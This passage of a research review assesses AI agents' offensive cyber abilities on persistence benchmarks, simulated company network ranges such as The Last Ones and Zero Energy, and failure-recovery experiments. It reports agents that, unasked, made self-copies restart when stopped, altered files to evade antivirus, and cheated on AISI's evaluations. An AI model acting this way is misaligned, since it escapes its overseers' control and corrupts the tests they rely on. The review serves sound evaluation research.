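To pass level 6, an agent must have a foothold that survives a series of disruptions. Each command the evaluator uses to cause a disruption or check for survival must finish within five minutes, so the whole series probably takes a few hours at most. By comparison, the median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases was 122 days.

Over 122 days, administrators may install updates, replace machines, let certificates expire or change passwords throughout the company. Some of these changes resemble the benchmark's disruptions, but they come at unpredictable times and in unplanned combinations. The intruder can also respond to them, which an agent in CyberPersistBench cannot do once it has finished its work.

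The more important difference is that nobody in the test is looking for the intruder. The evaluator knows where the foothold should be and checks that it works, so a foothold with a suspicious name in an obvious place scores the same as one an experienced investigator would miss. Dwell time, by contrast, depends heavily on concealment, as the BRICKSTORM cases showed.

A success rate of 42.4% therefore can't be converted into an expected number of days inside a network. An agent that passes every level could have its foothold discovered the next morning, while one that fails every task could stay for months in a company that never changes its passwords. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defences are fixed in advance and don't adapt to the agent, and they suggest longer tests with an adaptive defender as future work.

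CyberPersistBench also doesn't test whether an agent would try to keep access without being told to. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) offers some evidence that agents sometimes do. In its experiment, agents on an isolated network had to break into machines and copy themselves onto them. In two runs, an agent also set up its copy to restart if someone stopped it, though the instructions didn't ask for this and it earned the agent no credit. The researchers think the agent inferred this step from the general aim of keeping a copy running. They removed these restart mechanisms as they appeared, so the experiment doesn't show whether the copies would have lasted.

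### Models released since

CyberPersistBench's published scores describe an earlier generation of models. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the newer GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was available when the benchmark appeared, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dates from September 3. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describe two further releases in November, which the scores also don't cover.

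Blocked tasks will be a problem again in retesting. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives Fable strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and restricts Mythos to approved organisations. Because Fable's score would partly measure the safeguards, Mythos's score would be closer to what the model can do.

Irregular's results suggest that the newer models would do better. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on the long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scenarios require planning, adaptation and recovery from errors, but they do not test whether access survives a reboot. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol lost most of its footholds during set-up, where an agent has to investigate an unfamiliar system and correct its own mistakes, so a model that much better would probably score well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 42.4%. There is less reason to expect the newer models'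 footholds to be harder to find, since the two models evaded detection about equally well.

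## Controlled tests of moving through simulated company networks

An intruder whose foothold survives every restart still controls only one machine, and the data worth stealing is usually on another. Evaluators use cyber ranges to test whether AI agents can make that move, and agents have improved very quickly. Before April 2026, no model had completed either of AISI's two ranges. By December, two OpenAI models were completing a third, much harder range every time. None of the three ranges had security staff trying to stop the attack, which is the main reason for caution about what an agent would achieve in a real company.

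### Steps, machines and final goals

An evaluator can score an attack on a range by counting the steps the agent completes or the machines it takes over, or by checking only whether it reaches the final goal.

When designers have planned the route through a simulated network, they can number its steps and record how far each attempt gets. For the ranges in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts arranged machines, services and flaws into a chain of steps that starts once the attacker has access to the network. Counting steps is useful while no model can finish, because it distinguishes a model that stops at the second step from one that stops at the thirtieth.

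A step count is still a rough measure because one step may be far harder than the next. It also doesn't directly measure how far an attack spreads, since some steps, such as reconnaissance, don't take over a new machine.

Counting the machines an agent takes over comes closer to measuring lateral movement. In *AgentCyberRange*, the agent has to leave a marker file on each machine it takes over. If a task requires higher privileges, the file has to be in a folder that only an administrator can write to. A program checks for these files at intervals. Once it finds one, the machine counts even if the agent later loses access.

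Checking only the final goal suits a network with no planned route, because there are no set steps to count. But it gives no credit to an agent that nearly succeeds, and an agent that finds a shortcut can succeed without spreading far through the network.

### The Last Ones

AISI designed The Last Ones to represent an attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The network has about 20 machines in four segments, and AISI estimates that the 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three attempts out of ten, and it averaged 22 steps over all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with an average of 16.

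The average of 22 steps covers three complete attempts and seven failed ones. The complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the failed ones averaged about 18, a little more than halfway along the route.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. If two equally good models completed nine of twenty attempts between them, the split would be at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

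AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence that the newer version had improved. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the range as a simulation of an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. The newer one was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The first version's failure on Cooling Tower shows why exposure matters. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial equipment, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

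Completion rates on a long chain can rise steeply when an agent becomes slightly more reliable. If the 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, an agent that got through each step 96.3% of the time would complete the range in 30% of its attempts, and one that got through each step 98.4% of the time would complete it in 60%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures are only an illustration, but they help explain how a model can go from occasional to regular success without a large change in skill.

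### How quickly other models caught up

In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in the range The Last Ones and completed it in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

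Kimi K3 matters because its developer planned to release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which would let anyone run it privately and remove its safeguards. The best open model before it, GLM-5.2, reached only step 11 on average.

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stopped making progress. AISI points out that the record of steps alone doesn't show why. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for that step, or it may have failed at sustained effort, unable to keep planning and working through such a long operation.

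The models also differ widely in price. An attempt that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost as much as one with Claude Opus. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the leaders. Running it more times would help only if its failures were partly due to chance, and may not help if it keeps stalling at the same step.

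The Last Ones is now nearly too easy for the best models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 almost completed the simulation. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

### AgentCyberRange's networks

Researchers at Fudan University released AgentCyberRange in June 2026. Unlike AISI's ranges, it is public. It has eight networks, so the results depend less on the peculiarities of one design. Each network has 15 to 23 machines in three to seven segments, for a total of 156 machines. Only 43 are on an attack path. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services, so an agent that attacks every machine it finds will waste most of its effort.

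The agent can't reach most machines directly, so it has to take over a machine that connects two network segments and set up a route through it. The researchers call these post-exploitation tasks, meaning work an intruder does after breaking in, but the agent also has to break into the first machine.

Some of the networks include obstacles that The Last Ones lacks:

- Some machines restart periodically, so the agent needs a way back in, such as a connection it can reopen.
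- Defensive software blocks common malicious files. In one network, it also watches running programs and outgoing connections and shuts down suspicious ones.
- In selected networks, an AI agent plays the part of a defender and reacts to signs such as repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

These obstacles bring the tests closer to a real intrusion, but the published scores don't show how much each one affects the results. Keeping access is a listed technique for only one of the eight networks, and it has no separate success rate. *AgentCyberRange* also doesn't compare results with and without the simulated defender.

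### How GPT-5.5 and five other models did

Each of the six models ran in a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code and made three attempts at each network. An attempt could last up to 500 steps or two hours. The hints in the last column of the table include a network map and specific weaknesses.

| Model | Average score, no hints | Solved at least once in three attempts, no hints | Average score, detailed hints |
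|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 19.5% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.2% | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 12.2% | 13.0% |

The percentages fit a total of 41 targets, close to the 43 machines on the attack paths. If the total is 41, GPT-5.5 compromised 13 targets on average in one round of attempts at all eight networks, and 18 different targets over three rounds. The scores for Claude Opus 4.7 exclude 12 attempts it refused for safety reasons.

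Giving the models a map of the network hardly helped on its own. GPT-5.5's average rose from 31.7% to 32.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 15.0% to 10.6%. GPT-5.5 improved much more when the researchers also told it which weaknesses to look for, but it still missed more than half of the targets on average, so finding the weaknesses was not its only problem.

A separate part of the benchmark tests the kind of break-in that often starts an intrusion. It contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of them on average. Agents failed mainly because they didn't explore far enough. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six away.

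### One attempt is a poor guide

The same model's results on the same network could vary widely between attempts. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with a ready-made tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine, so it had the necessary skill in the failed attempt too.

This variation can change the ranking. In the single-attempt results, Qwen 3.7 Max came second with 19.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for fourth with 12.2%. Over three attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-highest average. GPT-5.5's lead is too large for this variation to erase, but the order of the next four models is mostly noise.

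Averages over all eight networks also hide large differences between them. The best agents took over nearly everything in some networks and never got beyond the entry point in others, so GPT-5.5's 31.7% doesn't predict the share of an organisation's own machines that the agent would capture.

### What the agents spent their effort on

The Fudan researchers sorted the agents' actions into seven categories. Reconnaissance and exploiting flaws made up the largest shares, with smaller but noticeable shares for looking for login details and building routes into further network segments.

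Human intruders seem to rely on logins more than agents do when spreading through a network, since ordinary remote services top Mandiant's list of lateral movement techniques. The agent figures count actions and Mandiant's count intrusions, so the two are not directly comparable. The AgentCyberRange networks also leave out attacks on Windows domains, the centrally managed accounts and machines that most companies use, so agents could not use some of the most common human methods.

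GPT-5.5 could use stolen logins when it found them. In one defended network with three segments, it broke into a reporting application, gained full control of the machine and searched a database there, where it found an administrator's login for a website in the second segment. It used that login to take over the website's machine, and from there it reached the third segment. It never found the login it needed for the last target.

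Other attempts failed because agents didn't search thoroughly. One network requires the agent to take over a company wiki, search it for passwords, use them to get into a source code repository, and find a flaw there that gives access to another application. Agents took over the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they missed the rest of the path. An experienced intruder would know that an internal wiki is a likely place to find passwords.

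The researchers then tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent program designed for penetration testing, on the tasks that all six models had failed, and it failed them too. It could scan the network and test for flaws, but it didn't search for information that would help with the next stage.

Agents also wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. An experienced tester chooses targets by looking at what services they run, which logins are available and what else a successful attack would open up. The agents often lacked this judgement, and the 113 machines off the attack paths gave them many chances to choose badly.

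### Noisy attacks and altered files

When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, some agents changed the file and quickly regained their foothold. This is evidence that they adapted, although the obstacle was easy to recognise because the file had disappeared.

The agents were much worse at avoiding detection. They repeatedly triggered honeypots, fake services that exist only to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs. In a monitored company, the first contact with a honeypot could start an investigation, but the benchmark doesn't directly penalize it because the score depends only on the marker files.

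But the instructions encouraged noise by telling the agents to work aggressively, keep moving and take over as many machines as possible. The agents may not have been trying to avoid detection, so their behaviour doesn't show how quiet they could be. To test stealth, researchers would have to tell the agents to be quiet or penalise them for making noise.

The researchers tested six models and concluded in June that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. That conclusion was fair for those models, but newer ones have since done far better on a harder network.

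### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results from a network with stronger security and no route planted by its designers, so the models had to find their own way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that its chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold out for much longer.

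GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) says the twelfth was lost to an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve straight successes don't prove that a model never fails, but a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of achieving them.

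GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it had almost completed The Last Ones, so better security evidently made a large difference to it. The success rate of the two newer models did not change, at least with the defences that AISI used.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the network as belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. It has three separate Active Directory "forests", for the company's general business, its management systems and its research. A forest is a group of accounts and machines with its own administration, and keeping them separate is meant to stop an intruder who controls one forest from automatically controlling the others. The network also has a dedicated machine for administrators'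 most sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines.

The agent started with a connection to the network but no login. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research domain, which it had to prove by recovering the stored form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

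GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, just over a third of the model's median time.

Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models, so the scores can't show whether OpenAI's models are ahead of Anthropic's or Google's on this kind of task.

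### A better starting point than intended

AISI discovered that a misconfigured router had made the task easier than planned by letting the agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. Zorz quotes AISI as explaining that this let the agent reach protected internal services, including the servers that control accounts, without first taking over any of the machines on the outside.

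This matters more for lateral movement than for the other abilities that Zero Energy tests. An intruder normally has to compromise one machine inthe network and work from there, but here the agent could get much of the same benefit from the router error. The results are therefore strong evidence that the two models can attack well-protected services and reach a difficult goal, but weaker evidence that they can spread from machine to machine.

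The result still has some meaning even with the mistake, because real networks contain unintended misconfigurations and finding them is part of an intruder's job. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on the range despite the flaw.

Several other conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards against misuse that apply in public use. It had also turned off a group of Windows protections that conflicted with the simulation, including one that isolates the login secrets intruders often steal to move between machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the agents may have had some recently fixed flaws to exploit in November.

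The network was also smaller and simpler than most real ones, with no employees, cloud services for managing logins, or old systems left in place. It is unclear whether this made the test easier or harder. Employees and cloud services would give an intruder more ways in, and forgotten old machines are often poorly protected. But a larger, messier network would also give an agent more to search and more chances to lose track of what it had learned.

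Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's conclusion. The two organisations used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". A well-protected company network can still contain one service that an agent can break, while a single target may give the agent no other service to try. The disagreement is a reason not to read AISI's perfect scores as a general ability to defeat good security.

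### What budgets and scaffolds hide

Some features of the tests make agents look weaker than they are, most importantly the limit on tokens or time. AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones, so its three completions in ten attempts were a lower bound.

A tighter limit on tokens or time could have badly misled evaluators about GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy. At least half of its successful attempts used more than 73 million tokens, so they would have failed under the 50-million-token limit that AISI set for the harder tasks in its suite of short challenges. All twelve attempts would have failed under AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit, since the fastest took more than five hours.

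The two-hour limit probably also affected AgentCyberRange's own results. GLM-5.1's attempts averaged 111 minutes, so many must have approached or reached the limit. GPT-5.5's averaged 85 minutes. The ranking may partly reflect how fast each model ran, which depends on the company hosting it as well as on the model itself.

The newer models in AISI's study with Irregular made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. The benefit of a larger budget has a limit, so Irregular recommends tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as successes become more common, and rises again when extra budget mostly prolongs hopeless attempts.

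AISI found that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Agents attacking a network can make many such checks, such as whether a login worked. It is much harder for them to check whether an action has alerted a defender, so a larger compute budget may improve their stealth less than their ability to break in. This is a guess based on the general pattern, and AISI did not test it.

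Basic scaffolds may also lower the scores. AISI says its simple scaffold understates what models can do on short tasks, and it lists better scaffolding among the changes that could improve the Zero Energy results. The evidence so far suggests that scaffolding affects scores less than the budget does. PentestGPT-V2's specialised program did not solve the tasks that general coding agents had failed, and more elaborate scaffolds raised scores only slightly in CyberPersistBench.

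AISI also gave the models no human help in Zero Energy. A human attacker could tell a stuck agent to try another route, or recognise that a wiki is worth searching. Scores for agents working alone therefore understate what a skilled person and an agent could do together, though AISI did not measure by how much.

### What defenders would change

By contrast, the lack of a defender raises the scores. UK AISI and CAISI note that a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm on The Last Ones. It can scan every machine, guess passwords and repeat failed attacks, using up only tokens.

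Zero Energy only partly fixes this. It had software that protects individual machines automatically, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. Such a team would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt and nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra's.

In CyberPersistBench, switching on built-in security controls reduced every model's successes in keeping access by at least two thirds, which gives a rough idea of how much defences can matter. That test used older models and fixed controls. GPT-6 Astra got past fixed controls in every completed attempt at Zero Energy, so the same reduction can't be assumed for newer models. A defender who responds also poses a different problem from fixed controls, because the agent may lose a machine it has already taken and have to find another way back.

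AgentCyberRange is the best evidence here on active defence, since some of its networks had a simulated defender who reacted to the agent. Its reports of triggered honeypots are more informative than its scores, because they show that GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries gave defenders many chances to catch them. GPT-6 Astra did hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's evasion tasks, so stealth may not have improved as fast as the ability to break in.

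A score can also overstate an agent's ability if the agent reaches the goal by exploiting the test itself. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A count of completed attempts is therefore only as reliable as the evaluator's check on how the agent completed them. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, using a misconfigured router is a legitimate attack if the router belongs to the simulated company, even though the designers never meant it to be a way in.

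The biases towards overstating and understating ability don't cancel out, because they affect different conclusions. The scores are mostly lower bounds on a model's ability to find and follow a long route through a network, because the limits on budget matter more there. For judging whether it could do so in a well-monitored company, the absence of defenders in the tests is the bigger problem. An attacker can remove many of the limits that hold agents back in tests by spending more money, and a typical success on Zero Energy already costs only $168, but the attacker would still face a real company's security team.

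Some organisations, however, behave as if they had no security team. For more than two weeks after the overlooked alert in CISA's case, the agency's network was in roughly the same condition as Zero Energy, with software that could detect an intruder but nobody responding to its alerts.

In April, AISI said it would build more realistic ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and in May it said it was working on adding active defences. Zero Energy followed in December with much better security but no incident responders. Until AISI adds them, its ranges can show that an agent can reach the most protected part of a network, but not how often it would get there before someone stopped it.

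## Experiments on recovering from failure

AISI's ranges have no security staff, so an agent that takes over a machine can expect to keep it. In a defended network, it would sometimes lose a machine or find its route blocked and have to try something else. Few experiments directly test how well agents recover from such setbacks.

### Failures that come too early

A failed run doesn't by itself show that an agent adapts badly. In tests published in August 2026, Shao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a memory task, but the same reasoning applies to adaptation. The agent has to find a randomly generated value, take 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value to get the final result. The evaluator records ten checkpoints. The third is exposure, which the agent reaches when the exact value appears in its output, and before then it has nothing to remember.

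Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15. Flash therefore looks bad at reusing information. But it saw the value in only 6 runs, and it completed 5 of those. Its overall success rate is the product of the two stages:

success rate = share of runs that reach exposure × success rate after exposure

33% = 40% × 83%

Nine of Flash's ten failures happened before exposure, so they are not evidence about its memory. The 83% is uncertain because it comes from completing five runs out of six, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

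According to the logs, in several runs Flash kept trying to log in to a remote-access service without a password and didn't explore the web services, where it could have found what it needed. This may explain why it so often missed the value, but the logs aren't enough to establish the cause, because Flash might have failed even if it hadn't spent time on the wrong service.

### A helpful message and an uninformative one

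To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues ran the same task instance three times. The agent received a helpful message after its second command in one run, an uninformative message of the same length at the same point in another, and no message in the last. Comparing the two kinds of message separates the effect of the information from the effect of being interrupted.

The first attempt at this failed for the same reason as many of Flash's runs. The helpful message reminded the agent of the value later in the task, but both runs got far enough to receive their messages in only two of five pairs. All four of those runs succeeded, so the experiment provided almost no evidence about whether the reminder helped.

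They then moved the message earlier and changed it to tell the agent which services were web services and which was for remote login. The message didn't reveal the value, where to find it or any password.

The larger study used 92 new task instances. Technical faults spoiled five of the runs with the uninformative message, which left 87 matched pairs. Flash saw the value in 57 runs with the uninformative message and in 83 with the helpful one. In 32 pairs, Flash saw the value in only one of the two runs, and in 29 of those it was the run with the helpful message. If the information had made no difference, either run would have been equally likely to be the one that succeeded, and a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 390,000 tries.

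Across all three conditions, Flash completed 205 of the 210 runs in which it saw the value. Its memory was therefore good enough for this task, and its main problem was finding the value.

The study also shows that small samples can mislead. In a pilot with five task instances, even the uninformative message seemed to help, since Flash saw the value in four runs with it and in two with no message. In the larger study, the rate was lower with the message (65%) than without it (73%).

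### The same message misleads a newer model

Shao and colleagues repeated the study with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same task instances, messages and limits. The result reversed.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, uninformative message | 57 of 87 (66%) | 90 of 91 (99%) |
| Saw the value, helpful message | 83 of 87 (95%) | 72 of 91 (79%) |
| Completed the task, uninformative message | 56 of 87 (64%) | 40 of 91 (44%) |
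| Completed the task, helpful message | 82 of 87 (94%) | 28 of 91 (31%) |
| Completed the task after seeing the value, all conditions | 205 of 210 (98%) | 90 of 249 (36%) |

The newer model hardly needed help finding the value, and the message meant to help made it less likely to find it. This effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, because in 19 of the 20 pairs with different outcomes, the model found the value only with the uninformative message. The difference in completed tasks, however, could be due to chance.

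Gemini 3.7 Flash also failed at a different stage. With the uninformative message, it saw the value in nearly every run but often failed afterwards, so its low completion rate does reflect trouble in the later stages. Shao and colleagues did not establish what went wrong there or why the message made results worse. One possible explanation is that the limits carried over from the earlier study, such as a cap of 1,024 tokens per response, suited the newer model less well, but the researchers didn't test this.

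An evaluator who assumed the old diagnosis still held would have blamed the wrong stage and offered help that made things worse. Evaluators therefore need to specify the model as carefully when they report why agents fail as when they report scores.

### When the preferred route closes

Two of Shao and colleagues' other tasks test adaptation directly. In the strategy-recovery task, the agent has a preferred route and a fallback that takes six actions in a fixed order. The preferred route works in one version of the task and fails in the others, with either a clear refusal or an ambiguous result. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 30 of their runs.

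If the runs were divided evenly between the versions, the preferred route failed in 20 of them. That is a small sample, since models that failed to recover 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of recovering all 20 times. The task was also forgiving, because a working fallback always existed and the first failure didn't alert anyone. The result shows that these models can switch routes when a good alternative is available, but a real network may have several alternatives that don't work.

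The other task tests how well an agent decides when to try again. The preferred route first gives an ambiguous result. In one version a second try succeeds, and in another the result stays ambiguous. Flash completed 8 of its 10 runs and Pro completed all 10, but no run reached a second ambiguous result. The agents generally switched to another route after the first ambiguous result, so the comparison the task was designed for never took place.

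These agents switched methods quickly, while GPT-5.6 Sol in CyberPersistBench kept retrying an installation that the system rejected each time. The tasks may explain the difference, since CyberPersistBench gives no credit for switching to another mechanism. Neither test shows how an agent would choose between retrying and switching if both were allowed and each failure made detection more likely.

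### Recovery within a whole operation

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests recovery as part of a full attack. Its designers study real incidents, identify the attackers' decisions and constraints, and turn these into attack trees, which diagram the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. They then build new environments that the models can't have seen in training. Some include simulated employees who may or may not fall for a deception, and monitoring tools that react to what the agent does.

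The benchmark has three levels: single tasks, a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree, and a full campaign with several possible routes. Irregular considers adaptation and recovery mainly at the campaign level. It records errors such as choosing the wrong branch, planning into a dead end and troubleshooting badly. It admits that its tools for tracking how errors build up over a long operation are still coarse.

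Scores have risen quickly. GPT-5.2-Codex completed no scenario, although it averaged about 80% on short tasks in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* attributes the failures to unreliable sequencing and adaptation rather than missing techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol later completed 7 of 11 scenarios at least once and averaged 28% over all attempts, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It still did worse when a task required long, coherent reasoning or quick decisions. In the most recent comparison, which refers to ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%.

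The jump from 27% to 59% doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra recovers better, because it could also come from making fewer mistakes, and Irregular publishes no separate score for recovery. Suppose a scenario has five hard steps, and an agent that fails at a step recovers half the time. If its first try at each step works 54% of the time, it gets past each step 77% of the time and completes the scenario in 27% of attempts. If its first try works 80% of the time, those figures rise to 90% and 59%, with no improvement in recovery. Completion would also rise to 59% if first tries still worked 54% of the time but recovery improved from 50% to 78%.

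These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that GPT-6 Astra's first tries did improve. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of attacks on real products with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better exploitation could account for much of the gain in the scenarios.

Step-by-step results would help to separate the two explanations. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a method for rating how difficult each step of a scenario would be for a person. The designers rate each step on five abilities, such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection, and combine the ratings c₁ to c₅ as follows:

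step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

The hardest ability mostly determines a step's score. For example, a step rated 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for avoiding detection and zero for everything else scores 3.2. The designers combine the step scores in the same way, then add as many as two points for planning and coordination over the whole scenario.

In Irregular's example, a ten-step imitation of the Russian espionage group APT29, lateral movement is the hardest step, rated 3.4, and the whole scenario is rated 5.4. An evaluator could use these step ratings to see whether an agent stopped at a step that people would also find hard. But the ratings describe a planned route and don't rate recovery separately. They count adapting in real time as part of avoiding detection. The article gives no results from AI models, so it doesn't show where GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts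 ended.

### Sticking to one idea, or never choosing one

Other researchers have looked for recurring mistakes in the logs of failed runs. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failures by five agent programs, which they ran with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

Of the failures, 42% were attributed to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning or losing track of information. The second group included forgetting earlier findings (18% of all failures), committing too early to one route (16%), endless reconnaissance (12%) and failing to connect the stages of an attack (12%). Missing tools or knowledge explained most failures on tasks of one to three steps. On a Windows network where attacks took five to ten steps, planning and memory problems accounted for 79% of failures.

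Deng and colleagues think the planning failures all happen because agents can't estimate how hard a route will be. An agent that can't estimate whether a route needs 3 more steps or 30 has no basis for deciding when to abandon it. In their own tests, PentestGPT-V2, the agent program they built to estimate difficulty, did much better than older programs. However, it solved none of the AgentCyberRange tasks that the general coding agents had failed, so poor estimates of difficulty are probably not the whole explanation.

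In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested whether better memory would help agents recover from failure. They ran two versions of an earlier program, PentestGPT, on three public practice machines. The older version used Kimi K2.5, and a person typed in the commands it chose. The newer version used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran without human help. It took over all three machines in every valid run, while the older version stalled on two.

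In all three stalled runs, the agent kept varying a tactic that wasn't working. In one, it spent about ten rounds guessing passwords although it had already found the right one. The password was the name of a file, and the agent had tried the file's contents. Lovelace and colleagues counted a run as stalled only if the agent had stopped finding anything new and wasn't trying a meaningfully different approach. A new username or command option didn't count as a different approach.

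They also gave both versions a record of what the agent had already explored. The record didn't improve either version's success rate, and it nearly tripled the older version's reasoning time per round. But the newer version never repeated its earlier exploration even without the record, and the researchers tested the older version with the record only on the machine it could already solve. The experiment therefore had the exposure problem too, and couldn't show whether the record helps an agent that has lost track of its findings.

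On a longer target, three exploratory runs with Claude Opus 5 failed in almost the opposite way. Each run used up its 60 decisions and created more than 50 small tasks to explore or test the same two services. Two of the final records contain no exploitation attempts, and the third contains four that gained no foothold. The agent kept dividing the work into smaller pieces and rarely committed to an attack. It hadn't forgotten its findings, since it never repeated a task with the same objective. Three runs are too few to show how common this is, and a crash removed an exploitation task from one run's record.

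An agent can also fail to adapt by giving up too soon or too late. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested several agent designs on 30 web challenges. With GPT-5, a single agent and a team that included a separate planner each solved 19 challenges at least once in three tries. The planner made success more consistent, raising the number solved in all three tries from 12 to 16. In failed runs, the single agent pursued plausible but irrelevant ideas, while the team often stopped before the 50-step limit. Stopping early earned no extra credit, but in a monitored network it would give an agent fewer chances to set off an alarm.

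How a failed run ends depends heavily on the model. *Reveree* (2026) classifies 852 failed runs in reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. The agent ran out of budget in 50% of them and gave up in 25%. But Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while one Claude Sonnet model ran out of budget in 95% of its own. An agent that gives up has clearly stopped adapting, but with more time, one that runs out of budget might have found another way or kept repeating itself.

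Researchers can misread why a run ended. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four older models 100 times each against the same server. In an early draft, Erdem attributed many of Claude Sonnet 4's failures to safety refusals, but the full logs showed that an overload of Anthropic's service had cut short 39 runs. The scaffold also prompted models to move on when they repeated themselves or stayed too long in one phase, so some of the apparent adaptation may have come from the scaffold.

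Most of these analyses involve models that are no longer among the best. *From Capabilities to Performance* listed looping, lost context and misused tools as common failures in 2025, and some of these faults also appear in the 2026 studies. But the newest models may no longer have many of them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed attempt on AISI's Zero Energy range, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

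### What investigators record about people

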